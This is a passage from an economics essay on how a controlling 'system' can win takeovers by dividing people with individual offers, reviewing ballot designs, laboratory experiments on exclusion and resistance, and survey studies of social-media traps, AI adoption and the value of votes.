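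Some courts and scholars have tried to solve this by treating a bid as coercive if shareholders who don't tender get a worse price. Bebchuk (2002), in *The Case Against Board Veto in Corporate Takeovers*, shows that even nearly equal prices can pressure shareholders to tender. If a bidder pays $100 now and promises $100 to everyone else in four months, the later payment is worth $98 to a shareholder whose discount rate is 6% a year. That $2 difference may decide whether he tenders, because the bid is much more likely to succeed whatever he does than to depend on his decision.

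A shareholder who tenders is answering both whether he wants the takeover to happen and whether he wants to sell his shares if it does. Bebchuk would ask these questions separately. The bidder could take control only if a majority voted for the takeover, and every shareholder could then sell at the same price, however he had voted. In one version, shareholders mark their tenders as approving or disapproving, and the bid goes ahead only if a majority approve. Israel included an arrangement of this kind in its company law.

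The town could do the same with two ballots. On the first, residents vote on whether the system should take control, which requires 501 yes votes. On the second, each says whether he wants the $1,000 a year if it does. A resident who values his say at $3,000 can vote no on the first ballot and still ask for the money on the second. If each of the others has a 50% chance of voting yes, voting yes would cost him about $50 on average, and it would no longer earn him the $1,000. If he valued his say at only $400, voting yes would be worth about $15 to him. The ballots block the takeover if residents would lose by it and allow it if they would gain. Everyone voting yes is still an equilibrium, because one vote wouldn't change the result, but a resident who opposes the takeover has no reason to vote for it.

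Bebchuk and Hart used a formal model to argue that combining a vote with an offer to buy works better than either alone. Kahan and Rock (2025) propose that shareholders vote separately on a deal and on whether to excuse the directors' conduct in arranging it.

The first ballot has to be secret, because the system could otherwise buy votes. Dal Bó (2007) showed that an outsider can control a committee's vote at no cost if it can reward decisive votes differently from others. In the town, the system could promise each resident $1 for a yes vote, or $2,001 if that vote turned out to be decisive. Voting yes would then leave each resident $1 better off whatever the others did. Everyone would vote yes, so no vote would be decisive, and the system would pay $1,001 in bribes.

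A secret ballot stops the system from rewarding individuals for voting yes, because it can't tell who did. But the system could still promise every resident a cent for each yes vote cast. This would persuade anyone who thinks their chance of casting the deciding vote is below 1 in 200,000. The rules should therefore also forbid payments that depend on the count.

A fair ballot can still approve a harmful takeover. In the earlier example of a divided town, the 600 residents who value their say at only $400 would outvote the other 401 and leave the town as a whole $442,000 a year worse off. Yarkoni, in *Skewed Voting*, argues that company votes tend to have this problem because pessimistic shareholders sell to optimistic ones until the average shareholder values the company more than the median one does. A two-thirds requirement would block this takeover, but it would also let 334 residents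 block one that was good for the town.

### Equal offers, reversal and veto

Residents could demand a ban on unequal offers, either instead of the two ballots or along with them. This would make it far more expensive to break an exact coalition. To pay one member $3,001, the system would have to pay everyone $3,001, or just over $3 million in total. If control is worth $2 million a year to the system, it couldn't afford this. The ban would also prevent it from paying 501 residents at the expense of the rest, if it covered charges as well as payments. According to *The logic of commitment*, people can commit themselves to defending the law when it treats them equally, which fits Weingast's account of how rulers divide their opponents. But the ban wouldn't prevent an equal offer of $1,000 to everyone who accepts. To do that, it would have to require the same payment to those who refuse, so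 that accepting brought no advantage. It would then have much the same effect as Bebchuk's second ballot.

A right to reverse the takeover limits how long a mistake lasts. For a resident with a discount factor of 0.95, a permanent takeover is as bad as losing $40,000 today, while one that the town ends after a year costs him $2,000. Residents need to exercise this right by vote. If they could reverse the takeover only by withdrawing their acceptances one at a time, each would give up $1,000 with little chance of changing the outcome, which is the same problem they faced when deciding whether to accept.

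The system also has to hand control back when the vote goes against it. Powell (2004) found that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to wasteful outcomes, because a side that is about to become much stronger can't credibly promise to act as if it were still weak. A bond could make the promise credible if someone outside the system's control held it. If the system valued control at $2 million a year and had the same discount factor, the bond would have to be more than $40 million. Even a bond that large wouldn't help if no one there still knew how to run the town.

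Giving every resident a veto would fully protect each of them from a takeover he opposed. The system would need all 1,001 to agree, so each would be pivotal and could demand at least the full value of his say. But a single resident could also block a takeover that everyone else wanted, or demand most of the gains for himself.

A veto for the town council avoids that problem, but councillors might use it to keep their own positions. Bebchuk makes this objection to vetoes by company boards. He would give a board enough time to prepare alternatives, and then let the shareholders decide.

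| Demand | What it prevents | What it doesn't prevent | What residents need to win it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, secret vote | Acceptance out of fear that others will accept | A majority harming a minority | A majority vote, or an outside legislature or court |
| Ban on unequal offers | Buying a few people cheaply | An equal offer that everyone accepts | The same, and a way to detect secret offers |
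| Right to reverse | Permanent loss | Loss until the town acts | 501 people who will refuse without it, and an outside guarantor |
| Veto | Takeovers that the holder opposes | Hold-ups and self-serving refusals | An existing rule, or agreement from everyone it would bind |

The residents are unlikely to win the first two by bargaining. A system that expects to lose a fair vote has nothing to gain by agreeing to one, and a system that relies on cheap, unequal offers won't give them up voluntarily. The right to reverse is easier to bargain for, because the system might prefer revocable control to none. But it will grant that right only if it believes 501 residents would otherwise refuse.

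While the town still has its say, it can adopt any of these rules by majority vote. Voting for a rule is much easier than refusing an offer, because a resident who refuses gives up $1,000 even if everyone else accepts, but he loses nothing by voting for a rule that fails. Even residents who have already accepted have a reason to support a rule against further acceptances, since they would keep both the money and their say.

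This opportunity ends at the 501st acceptance. After that, the system decides which rules the town adopts, and it no longer has to offer the residents anything for their cooperation. If acceptances are permanent, the residents' position weakens even earlier. After 400 acceptances, a blocking coalition needs 501 of the 601 people left, and after 500 it needs everyone who remains. The additive town has no such deadline, but each acceptance gives the system a little more control, so the residents have less to bargain with the longer they wait. Customers of one company, or citizens of many countries, may have no common vote with which to adopt a rule. They would need to persuade a legislature or a court to act for them, and their leverage would depend on how much the system already influenced that body.

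## Laboratory experiments on offers that divide a group

In the models, a seller can buy Ann's signature for $1, and a selfish person who profits from a neighbour's loss won't help that neighbour unless he might be next. Economists have tested both predictions in experiments with paid volunteers. The stakes are small, but the experimenter can set exactly what each player gains by accepting and what the group loses if the offer succeeds, which nobody can do in a real takeover.

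### Exclusive contracts, with and without talking

Landeo and Spier (2009) tested naked exclusion, in which a seller pays customers not to buy from a cheaper rival. One participant played the seller and two played buyers. Some sellers had to offer both buyers the same amount, while others could offer them different amounts. Some pairs of buyers could exchange non-binding messages before answering.

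*Naked exclusion in the lab* (Boone, Müller and Suetens, 2011) reports that when offers had to be equal, letting buyers talk made exclusion less likely and led sellers to offer more. Exclusion was more likely when the seller could make unequal offers, but only if buyers could talk.

The payoffs in Boone and colleagues' own experiment help explain this. Each buyer got 500 points if both refused, because the rival then entered the market. If either signed, the rival stayed out and each buyer got 165 points, plus the seller's payment if she had signed. Suppose the seller offers both buyers 200 points. Signing guarantees a buyer 365, while refusing gets her 500 or 165, depending on the other buyer. She should refuse if she thinks the other has more than about a 60% chance of refusing, and a message might convince her of that. But if the seller offers her 336, signing gets her 501 whatever the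 other buyer does, so no message can give her a selfish reason to refuse.

Sellers seem to have responded to this, because Landeo and Spier saw more divide-and-conquer offers when buyers could talk. Their result is about how unequal offers affect buyers who can talk, and it isn't evidence that those buyers would have done better if they couldn't.

Exclusion was also more common when a participant chose the payments than when the experimenters fixed them, at least among buyers who could talk. Tests with fixed payments may understate what a seller can achieve. Landeo and Spier (2012), in *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure*, later added a fourth participant as the potential rival. Buyers got better at refusing together when they and the rival could exchange messages. A competitor that the system would shut out might also help the town refuse by exchanging messages with residents, without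 paying anyone.

### Asking one buyer at a time

Boone and colleagues recruited 198 students in Copenhagen, who played 20 rounds with changing partners and earned about €19 each. Keeping the rival out was worth 450 points to the seller and cost each buyer 335, so the seller could afford to compensate one buyer but not both. The buyers couldn't talk to each other.

| How the seller made its offers | Exclusion predicted | Exclusion observed | Average paid per success |
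|---|---|---|---|
| The same to both, at once | Anywhere from 0% to 100% | 53% | 286 points |
| Different, at once | 100% | 59% | 254 points |
| One at a time, second buyer sees the first offer | 100% | 81% | 248 points |
| One at a time, first offer hidden from the second buyer | 100% | 74% | 261 points |

Sellers who could make different offers at the same time did not succeed significantly more often than sellers who had to make equal ones. Asking one buyer at a time raised the success rate, a difference significant at the 1% level. In theory, this approach should have cost the seller at most one point, for the same reason that Ann signed for $1, but in practice it cost about 250.

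Divide and conquer worked poorly because buyers sometimes turned down offers that a selfish person would always take. When both offers arrived at once, buyers refused 29% of offers above 335 points. Sellers who used the strategy averaged 119 points a round, compared with 183 for sellers who made other pairs of offers.

First buyers almost never accepted 35 points or less. Boone and colleagues compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. People often reject small shares in that game even though doing so costs them money.

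However, first buyers also had a selfish reason to refuse. When the second buyer could see the first offer, exclusion failed 49% of the time after a first buyer refused. Many sellers then offered the second buyer too little, and some second buyers turned down even high offers. A 49% chance of keeping 335 points is worth about 164 points, so a first buyer who knew the odds should have rejected any offer below that. Sellers offered first buyers 182 points on average, only slightly more than refusing was worth.

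Ann's $1 price depended on her being certain what would happen if she refused. Buyers in the laboratory were not certain, so one could gain by refusing a small payment even without an agreement with the other buyer.

Second buyers gave up very little by refusing. In the same treatment, the payments they accepted after a first refusal averaged 346 points. Turning down that much cost a buyer 11 points, or about three euro cents, and saved the first buyer 335. Someone who cared even slightly about the other player would refuse. We can therefore infer little about a resident who would have to give up $1,000.

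The effect of approaching buyers one at a time also depended on what players had experienced before. In an earlier version, everyone first played the game with equal offers. Approaching buyers one at a time then raised exclusion only if the second buyer didn't know the first buyer's terms. Boone and colleagues suggest that people who had done fairly well by refusing together expected similar results later.

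Secrecy weakened sellers in the experiment by Landeo and Spier, but in the one by Boone and colleagues, making secret offers to both buyers at once did not clearly protect the buyers. Exclusion was about as common as with public offers, and sellers paid less for it than when they had to make equal offers.

The experimental results are more consistent on two other points. Buyers accept more often as the payment rises, even when both would be better off refusing. In an experiment by Smith, which Boone and colleagues summarise, exclusion became more likely when the seller needed fewer signatures.

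### A leader who shares the gains

Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui tested Weingast's model of a leader who favours some citizens, with one player as the leader and two as citizens. If the leader leaves the citizens alone, he gets 6 and they get 8 each. If he takes from one and rewards the other, he gets 8, the victim gets 2 and the favoured citizen gets 9. The citizens can stop him only if both challenge him, which leaves him with nothing and each of them with 7. Each challenger loses 1 whether or not the challenge works.

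A favoured player who helps stop the leader therefore gives up 2 and saves the victim 5. If the game lasts only one round and she cares only about her own money, she won't help, and the victim should give in. Promises shouldn't change this, because the victim has no reason to believe them.

*Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (Cason and Mui, 2007) found that promises did have an effect. Leaders left both players alone 7% of the time when the players couldn't exchange messages, and 25–37% of the time when they could, depending on whether they talked before or after the leader chose. Players wrote different messages when leaders could see them, and leaders used those messages to decide whom to take from.

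*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) added groups that stayed together for several rounds. Its data cover 522 people at universities in the United States and Australia, including 144 from the earlier study. Most earned between US$25 and US$40, or between A$30 and A$60. Senders could indicate only whether they intended to challenge, and leaders couldn't see the messages. The figures below exclude the first 20 rounds, when people were still learning the game.

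| How long groups stayed together | Leader took, no messages | Leader took, messages | Both challenged, no messages | Both challenged, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| 8 rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| A random number, 8 on average | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

The last two columns count only rounds in which the leader took from one player and rewarded the other. Messages reduced taking in every kind of group. In one-tailed tests, the reduction was significant at the 5% level in three kinds but only at the 10% level in the eight-round groups. Staying together without messages had a clear effect only over 50 rounds. Results also varied widely around the averages. Among the six sessions of 50-round groups with messages, the rate of joint resistance ranged from 0% to 89%.

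The favoured player's message mattered most. Both players challenged at most 4% of the time when only the victim promised to, but between 48% and 70% of the time when both promised. A victim gains on average by challenging if the favoured player has more than a 1 in 6 (16.7%) chance of also challenging. In the eight-round groups without messages, favoured players challenged only 12.8% of the time, so victims would usually have done better to give in. A promise from the favoured player raised the chance enough for a purely selfish victim to challenge.

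Keeping groups together also gives the leader time to retaliate. Among the eight-round games that the leader mostly won, there were nine in which only the favoured player challenged him in the first round. In eight of those nine, he then switched to taking from her.

To test whether fear of retaliation was deterring people, Cason and Mui ran more eight-round groups in which they reshuffled the players' labels every round, so that the leader couldn't tell who had challenged him. Favoured players then challenged 30.2% of the time instead of 12.8%, and joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%. Both increases were statistically significant. Because the reshuffling was the only change, this is good evidence that the threat of retaliation deters people who would otherwise help.

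A blocking coalition in the town would therefore benefit if its members could see who refused but the system couldn't. This is hard to arrange when the system pays everyone who accepts, because it can tell from its payment records who refused. The residents could still hide their discussions from the system, and in these experiments private messages helped even when the leader could see who had challenged him.

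### When accepting helps the others

In all these games, accepting the offer harms someone else. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which accepting help from an AI may have benefited the other players. They recruited 243 people online, in 81 groups of three, who took turns proposing trades of coloured chips. Each player valued the chips differently, so a trade could leave both sides better off. Each player received $10 plus a bonus that averaged $4.50.

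Each group played three games, with a different kind of help available in each. An *adviser* suggested a move, a *coach* commented on the move a player had planned, and a *delegate* made the move itself, which the player could not overrule. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, powered all three. Players decided each turn whether to use the help available.

When asked which they would want in future, 44% of participants chose the adviser, 21% chose no AI, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach. But only the delegate seemed to help groups earn more. In an earlier study, groups without AI had achieved 53.7% of the largest possible gain from trade. Access to the delegate added 8.4 percentage points to that, compared with 0.6 for the adviser and 2.6 for the coach. The delegate's effect had a p-value of 0.033, or 0.10 after correction for testing three kinds of help.

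In games with the delegate, players who never used it to make an offer earned about 22% more than players in the earlier study, and slightly more than those who did use it. If other people's delegation caused the higher earnings, delegating has a positive externality, and everyone who insists on making their own offers lowers the others' earnings. The collective failure would then be people's reluctance to accept the delegate, as Segal's model predicts.

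The evidence for this is weak. The difference between non-users and the earlier players had a p-value of 0.054, or 0.16 after correction. Zhu and colleagues point out that better bargainers may have chosen to play without the AI. They also note that in games with the adviser, non-users gained nothing, although players in those games made about as many successful AI-assisted offers of similar quality. The AI took about 10 seconds to respond in a 60-second turn, which left users of the adviser and the coach less time to act. Players didn't know whether others were using AI, and might have bargained more warily if they had.

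The true group effect is also probably smaller than the measured 8.4 points. In simulations where the AI played all three parts, groups achieved 59.5% of the possible gain, 5.8 points more than people had achieved alone. People who were given a delegate used it for only about half their offers, so it would be surprising if it helped them by more than 5.8 points.

Even if the effect is real, people who avoided the delegate were not necessarily making a mistake. One participant liked the adviser because it left her with "full control", which the experiment's measure of success did not count. The study also did not test whether people would hand over shared decisions permanently, since anyone who delegated one move could make the next one personally. It does suggest that whether refusing a system's help is public-spirited depends on whether accepting it helps or harms everyone else.

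### From three players to a thousand residents

The experiments on exclusion and resistance are most useful for comparing conditions. They used random assignment or controlled changes in the rules, so the differences between conditions probably came from messages, the order of offers or hidden identities. These factors could matter in larger groups too, but the rates measured in the experiments are much less likely to apply there.

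In the Copenhagen games with equal offers, buyers accepted about 35% of the time. If two buyers each accept independently with that probability, the seller gets at least one signature 58% of the time, close to the 53% that Boone and colleagues observed. If the town's 1,001 residents accepted at the same rate, only about 350 would accept, and the takeover would almost certainly fail. At a rate of 55%, it would almost certainly succeed. A modest change in the acceptance rate can therefore decide the outcome in a large group, and we can't infer from the laboratory rates whether more than half of the residents would accept.

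Promises are also harder to rely on when many people have to keep them. If the two players in each of Cason and Mui's pairs were equally reliable and acted independently, each kept a mutual promise to challenge about 69% to 83% of the time. At those rates, the town would need about 600 to 720 promises just to expect 501 refusals. Residents might also keep their promises less often than the players did, since a resident can break a promise and still hope that enough others will refuse.

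More importantly, the players had far more influence than a resident would. With two buyers and one signature enough, a buyer decides the outcome whenever the other refuses. When a leader falls only if both players challenge him, either player can make resistance fail by staying out. These experiments therefore test whether people trust one another to refuse, but barely test whether someone would refuse when his choice has a 1 in 1,001 chance of mattering.

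None of the players risked a permanent loss, either. A buyer who signed in one round could refuse in the next, with the same options as before and a better idea of how other people behaved. The town might get only one attempt, and its residents would be giving up a say whose value no experimenter had set in points.

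## What people would pay for the benefit, and for keeping their say

Outside the laboratory, researchers have to find out what the benefit and the loss are worth to people, usually by offering them money. They ask how much money someone would want in exchange for giving up a product, or the least they would accept for their vote. The answers are easy to misread, because the amount a person would want for giving something up alone can be very different from what they would gain or lose if everyone gave it up.

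### Why one person's price cannot reveal a trap

Suppose researchers visit the threshold town after the takeover and ask a resident how much they would have to pay him to stop taking the system's money. He would answer $1,000 a year, because he has lost his say whether or not he takes the money. He would give the same answer if he had valued his say at $400, making him $600 better off after the takeover, or at $3,000, making him $2,000 worse off. His answer measures only what he would lose by refusing while everyone else keeps accepting.

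Economists normally treat this price as the user's gain from a product. That is correct if people who don't use the product are unaffected by it, an assumption that Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, dropped. Let *X* be the share of other people who use a free product. A person gets *u*(1, *X*) from using it and *u*(0, *X*) from not using it, and both are measured against a world where nobody uses it, so *u*(0, 0) is zero. The price he would need to give it up alone is

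*u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*)

but what he gains from the product's existence is only *u*(1, *X*). He is in a *product market trap* if his price is positive while *u*(1, *X*) is negative. He then uses the product and would prefer that nobody did. This can happen only if *u*(0, *X*) is negative, meaning that other people's use harms those who abstain. In the town with a $3,000 say, accepting leaves a resident at −$2,000 and refusing leaves him at −$3,000, so he is in a trap even though his individual price is a healthy $1,000.

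To detect a trap, researchers therefore have to ask people about a world without the product, and give them a reason to answer honestly.

### How students priced TikTok and Instagram

Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed American college students online in the summer of 2023. They told active TikTok or Instagram users that they would pay students to deactivate their accounts for four weeks and would check compliance by visiting profiles and asking for screenshots of phone use.

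The researchers then asked each student whether she would deactivate her account for a given amount. If she said yes, the next amount was lower, and if she said no, it was higher, until they had narrowed her price to a $20 range. A computer separately generated an offer. If the offer was above her price and the researchers picked her, she would get the full offer for deactivating. If it was below her price, she would keep her account and get nothing.

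Under these rules, her answers affect whether she makes the deal but not how much she is paid, so exaggerating can only hurt her. Suppose she would deactivate for $50 but claims to need $90. If the computer offers $70, she misses a deal that would have left her $20 better off.

After practising with a ride-sharing account, the students said how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own social media accounts. They first gave a price for deactivating while everyone else at their university stayed on the platform, and then a price for deactivating if the researchers had also asked every other participating student there to do so for money.

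Finally, each student said what she would choose if she could decide for everyone. The researchers would pick one student to choose anonymously between keeping things as they were and deactivating all participants' accounts, including her own. They would pay the others just enough to make up for the deactivation, so she didn't need to worry about making them worse off. If she preferred a shutdown without any payment, they tested how much money she would turn down to keep everyone's accounts active. If she preferred to keep the accounts active, they looked for the payment that would change her mind. The shutdown would end for everyone if she returned to the platform, so she couldn't keep using it while her classmates were off it.

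Like Bebchuk's two ballots, the survey separated what a student wanted for herself from what she wanted for everyone.

| Average value of four weeks' access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users, if they deactivate alone | $55 | $47 |
| Users, if other participants have also been asked to deactivate | $39 | $37 |
| Users, if they decide for everyone | −$24 | −$6 |
| Users and non-users, if they decide for everyone | −$43 | −$9 |

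A negative value means that students would on average pay to have the platform switched off. The TikTok figures come from the published article, and its authors repeat them in a policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*. The Instagram figures come from the November 2024 draft. The averages in the 2023 working paper are slightly different.

On average, TikTok users would have needed to be paid $55 to quit alone, but would have paid $24 for everyone, including themselves, to quit. Together, these amounts imply that quitting alone would leave the average user $79 worse off than if nobody around her used TikTok. As a rough check on this figure, students who already didn't use TikTok would have paid an average of $65 for the others to quit.

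Among users, 60% on TikTok and 46% on Instagram preferred a shutdown, while 92% and 86% would have needed payment to quit on their own. At least 52% of the TikTok users and 32% of the Instagram users must therefore have been in a trap, preferring a shutdown but needing payment to quit alone. The median Instagram user valued the platform's existence at $10, so a majority would have voted to keep it, even though the average valuation was negative.

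The students' prices also bear on whether an agreement to quit would hold. About 70% still wanted payment to leave when their classmates had been asked to leave too, which suggests that most weren't staying only because their classmates did. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that helping people to coordinate might not be enough. A pact to quit could be more like one in the additive town, where every member gains by breaking it, than one among exactly 501 refusers in the threshold town. This evidence is limited, because the students' friends elsewhere would still have been on the platforms, and the students might have left more readily if those friends were leaving too.

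Bursztyn and colleagues also asked users who preferred a world without the platform why they kept using it. On Instagram, 76% mentioned a fear of missing out. On TikTok, 40% did, and 33% mentioned addiction. Addiction is closer to the self-torturer's problem, since it could keep someone on an app even if none of her friends used it.

### How reliable are these prices?

The mass shutdown never took place. The researchers had said it would go ahead at any university where they recruited two-thirds of the students, but the survey company's panel included only about 7% of undergraduates at the colleges in the sample. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that their approach "may come close to the boundary of deception", but maintain that they told no lies.

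Students in the Instagram and maps surveys put the chance that enough people would join at about 45%, so many seem to have taken the possibility seriously. Those who thought it more likely did not value the platform's existence more highly. But each student had only a small chance of being picked to decide for everyone, so she had little financial reason to think hard about her answer.

The participants also differed from other users. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to provide their account names and join the study. Of the Instagram users who declined, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part. The average Instagram user at these colleges therefore probably valued the platform's existence more than the table shows, and might have valued it positively.

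A comparison by Bursztyn and colleagues raises a more serious doubt. They ran the same survey about navigation apps such as Google Maps, which should do little to make non-users feel left out. The average value fell from $49 when users gave the apps up alone to $17 when they decided for everyone. Part of that $32 drop could come from a dislike of large technology companies, a dislike of other people staring at their phones, or something about the questions.

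Instagram's value fell by $53, compared with $32 for maps. The $21 difference is statistically significant at the 1% level, which is good evidence that Instagram harms non-users more than maps do. But if the drop for maps was entirely an artefact, and the same artefact affected the other surveys, the corrected averages would be positive, at about $26 for Instagram and $8 for TikTok. If the drop reflects a real dislike of these products, no correction is needed, because the amount people would pay to be rid of them should include that dislike.

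The answers also depended on how the question was worded. Although 60% of TikTok users preferred a four-week shutdown among participants at their university, only 33% said they would rather live in a world without TikTok. For Instagram, fewer users chose the shutdown (46%) than preferred a world without the platform (57%). The study shows convincingly that individual prices overstated what these platforms were worth to the students, but it is much less certain that the platforms were worth less than nothing on average.

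A company can exploit this gap by making life worse for non-users, which raises the price people would pay without making the product any better. The principal in Segal's model gains in the same way, by making refusal worse. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple, whose phones display messages from other iPhones in blue bubbles and messages from Android users in green ones. The green bubbles do nothing for iPhone owners except show them who doesn't have an iPhone.

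Similar traps may exist elsewhere. In a separate survey of 500 Americans, 44% of people who owned products from a luxury brand said they would prefer a world without the brand. The question was hypothetical, so respondents did not have to give anything up.

### Parents who buy AI and would ban it

Parents deciding whether to buy an AI subscription for a teenager face a related problem, because a pupil's position in the class depends on what the other pupils do. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 1,992 parents of 13- to 18-year-olds in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. They then ran several smaller experiments.

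Parents stated the most they would pay for three months of a premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's schoolwork. They gave a separate answer for each of four cases, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. One parent in 100 would receive either the subscription or a sum of money, under rules like those in the social media study. Only the answer for the case closest to the real level of use would count. The working paper, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), reports that only 49.9% of parents passed a test question on these rules, and that the rest could not continue.

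On average, parents would pay $1.83 more for every 10-percentage-point rise in other teenagers' use. They would pay about $11 more, an increase of over 60%, when 80% of other teenagers used AI than when 20% did. Another 186 parents each saw only one case. Those in the 20% case would pay $17.98 and those in the 80% case $26.02, about 45% more. The effect therefore appears even when parents are asked once instead of four times, though it may be somewhat smaller than the main experiment suggests. Parents also wanted the subscription for other reasons, since they would pay about $18 even when few other teenagers used AI.

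Bursztyn and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether higher use by others makes AI more attractive to parents because they take popularity as a sign of quality. If so, learning that more teenagers used AI should have improved parents' opinion of it and made them less keen to ban it, but it did neither. Among parents who supported a ban but let their own child use AI, the most common type of explanation, given by about 20%, was that they didn't want the child to fall behind.

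In the main experiment, all the parents read that AI improved students' writing and language work while they were using it. A random half also read a warning that high school students who had used an AI model for learning scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning when they later took a test without it.

The warning changed what parents believed about AI's effect on thinking skills, but not what they would pay. It also increased the share who said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI tools, from 44% without the warning to 57% with it.

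The same thing would happen in the threshold town if residents learned that their say was worth $3,000 instead of $400. They would have a strong new reason to vote against the takeover, but almost no new reason to turn down $1,000. A campaign that explains a collective loss might therefore win many more votes against a takeover but persuade very few more people to boycott it.

The parallel is not exact, because the warning described harm to the child who uses AI, which a parent can avoid by not buying the subscription. This may be why parents did lower the price they would pay when Bursztyn and colleagues strengthened the warning with a summary of a report that drew on much more research. They would still pay more when more teenagers used AI.

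The study also doesn't show how much parents would give up to get the ban they favoured. The question about a ban was a hypothetical yes-or-no question covering all AI tools, and saying yes cost parents nothing, whereas the price they stated was for one particular subscription. We therefore can't subtract one answer from the other, as we can with the students' answers about TikTok.

Many of them might want a narrower rule. In a smaller experiment with 202 parents, 56% supported banning apps that solve maths problems for the student, but only 39% supported banning a structured AI tutor. Demand for both tools rose by similar amounts as more of the other teenagers used them.

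### What people would need to give up AI

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated how much American adults who use AI chatbots would have to be paid to go without them for a month. In March 2026, they asked each of about 1,900 users whether they would give up all such tools for a single amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The shares who said no at each amount form a demand curve.

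The average was $124.50 a month, up from $98 in July 2025. But the median was about $11.40, so half of the users would have stopped for that much or less. The average is much higher because a minority value the tools very highly, and 12% turned down even $500. Multiplying the average by 115 million users and 12 months gives about $172 billion a year.

The questions were hypothetical, and people often answer differently when real money is involved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that someone might need more than 12 times the monthly amount to stop for a year. The average counts valuations above $500 as $500, so it would be higher without that limit.

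More importantly, each person was asked about giving up AI on their own. A student whose classmates all use it, or an employee whose colleagues do, might need $124.50 to stop, mainly because they would fall behind. Another user might need the same amount because AI saves her many hours of dull work. The two answers look identical in the data, but only the second user's gain would remain if everyone had the tools. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they leave out harms and benefits to other people, so their $172 billion estimates what users would need to stop one at a time. We can infer very little from it about what they would lose if they all stopped together.

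The error can also go in the other direction. Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026), in *Demand for Conversational AI*, asked 1,989 Americans to compare AI services for office tasks, studying, wellness, friendship and romance. Romance came last, and making the service free raised interest in companions less than in practical tools. But participants rated other people's interest higher than their own, and this gap was largest for the least respectable uses.

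Ash and colleagues interpret the gap as stigma, which makes people understate their interest or go without something they would enjoy. After correcting for this, they find that a free AI romantic companion has positive value for consumers. They call the result the mirror image of the social media trap, in which social pressure makes people use a product, such as TikTok, that they would prefer not to exist.

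The correction assumes that the gap reflects concealed demand. People might instead be wrong about how much others want an AI partner, in which case there is less hidden value. Still, the example shows that other people can influence a refusal as much as an acceptance, so a low acceptance rate doesn't prove that the benefit is small.

### The price of one vote

The price of a say has the same ambiguity, since it can mean the value of one person's influence or the value of collective self-government. At even odds, a self-interested resident of the threshold town would give up his influence over the takeover for $76, although living in a town that governs itself is worth $3,000 to him. The gap is far larger in a national election. Someone who would gain $10,000 from his party's victory, and has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding it, should sell his vote for a tenth of a cent.

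Real people want more than that. Güth and Weck-Hannemann (1997) noted in *Do People Care about Democracy?* that many people vote although one vote can hardly ever change a national result. They gave people a chance to sell their right to vote in the German parliamentary election of 16 October 1994, under rules that made it best to state their true minimum price. If someone refuses a substantial sum, his influence over the result can't be the reason, unless he greatly overestimates it.

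Tontrup and Morton also offered people money for their voting rights in a real election. More people refused to sell than later voted, so at least some kept a right they didn't use. People were more willing to take money for staying at home than for giving up the right to vote, although both deals would have the same effect on the count and only the first would let them keep that right.

A system could exploit this difference to gain control. Paying people not to use their say might be much cheaper than paying them to sign it away, and would give the system nearly as much control as long as they didn't vote.

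Tontrup and Morton conclude that people value their democratic rights and their status as voters, whatever effect their votes have. Some may also have refused because they think selling a vote is wrong. A person who thinks this can refuse any price without considering how much worse his life would be without elections. He would also refuse on this principle only if he recognised the offer as an attempt to buy his vote. He would probably resist a system that offered a useful service, and gained control as a side effect, much less than he would resist someone offering cash for his vote.

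People will also pay to make decisions that affect only a small part of their lives. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz separated the value of control from the value of its results. Participants could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or hand both decisions to someone else. The researchers found the terms on which each participant was indifferent between keeping control and handing it over. On those terms, each option amounted to a gamble with known odds and payoffs, and each participant later priced their two gambles with no decision attached.

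Suppose a woman is indifferent between deciding for herself and delegating, but later values the gamble from deciding at $20 and the gamble from delegating at $23. Staying in control must be worth $3 to her. Bartling, Fehr and Herz found that most participants in their study gave up money in this way to stay in control.

This experiment is better evidence than a refusal to sell a vote, because the participants had no strong moral rule against delegating. But each participant controlled the whole decision, while a resident of the town has almost no control over its decisions by himself. His small share might give him a little of the same satisfaction or none, and philosophers disagree about whether such a share matters apart from its results. The experiment also shows only that people like to decide for themselves, not that they would pay for their neighbours to keep a vote.

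### The price of everyone's vote

To find out what self-government is worth to people, researchers have to ask about everyone losing it together. In a 2023 study in Brazil, France and the United States, Alícia Adserà, Andreu Arenas and Carles Boix asked people to choose between hypothetical societies that differed in income, in whether they had free elections, and in other ways. By comparing how much each feature affected the choices, they estimated that people would need a very large rise in income to make up for losing free elections.

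The survey question covers the whole government, so it is much closer to the one the town faces, but people who chose a poorer democracy didn't actually become poorer. They may also have imagined secret police and censorship when they read that a society had no elections, in which case their answers include what they would pay to avoid those too. The vote-buying experiments offered real money, but for something that barely affected anyone's government.

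The method that Bursztyn and colleagues used on students could combine the strengths of both. In a club or a students' union, researchers could ask each member the least he would accept to give up his own vote while the others kept theirs, and the least he would accept to let an outside manager make every decision for a year. They could then carry out one randomly chosen member's answer. If members sold their own votes cheaply but wanted a high price for the takeover, an outsider could easily capture the club by making each member a separate offer, even though the members valued their say.

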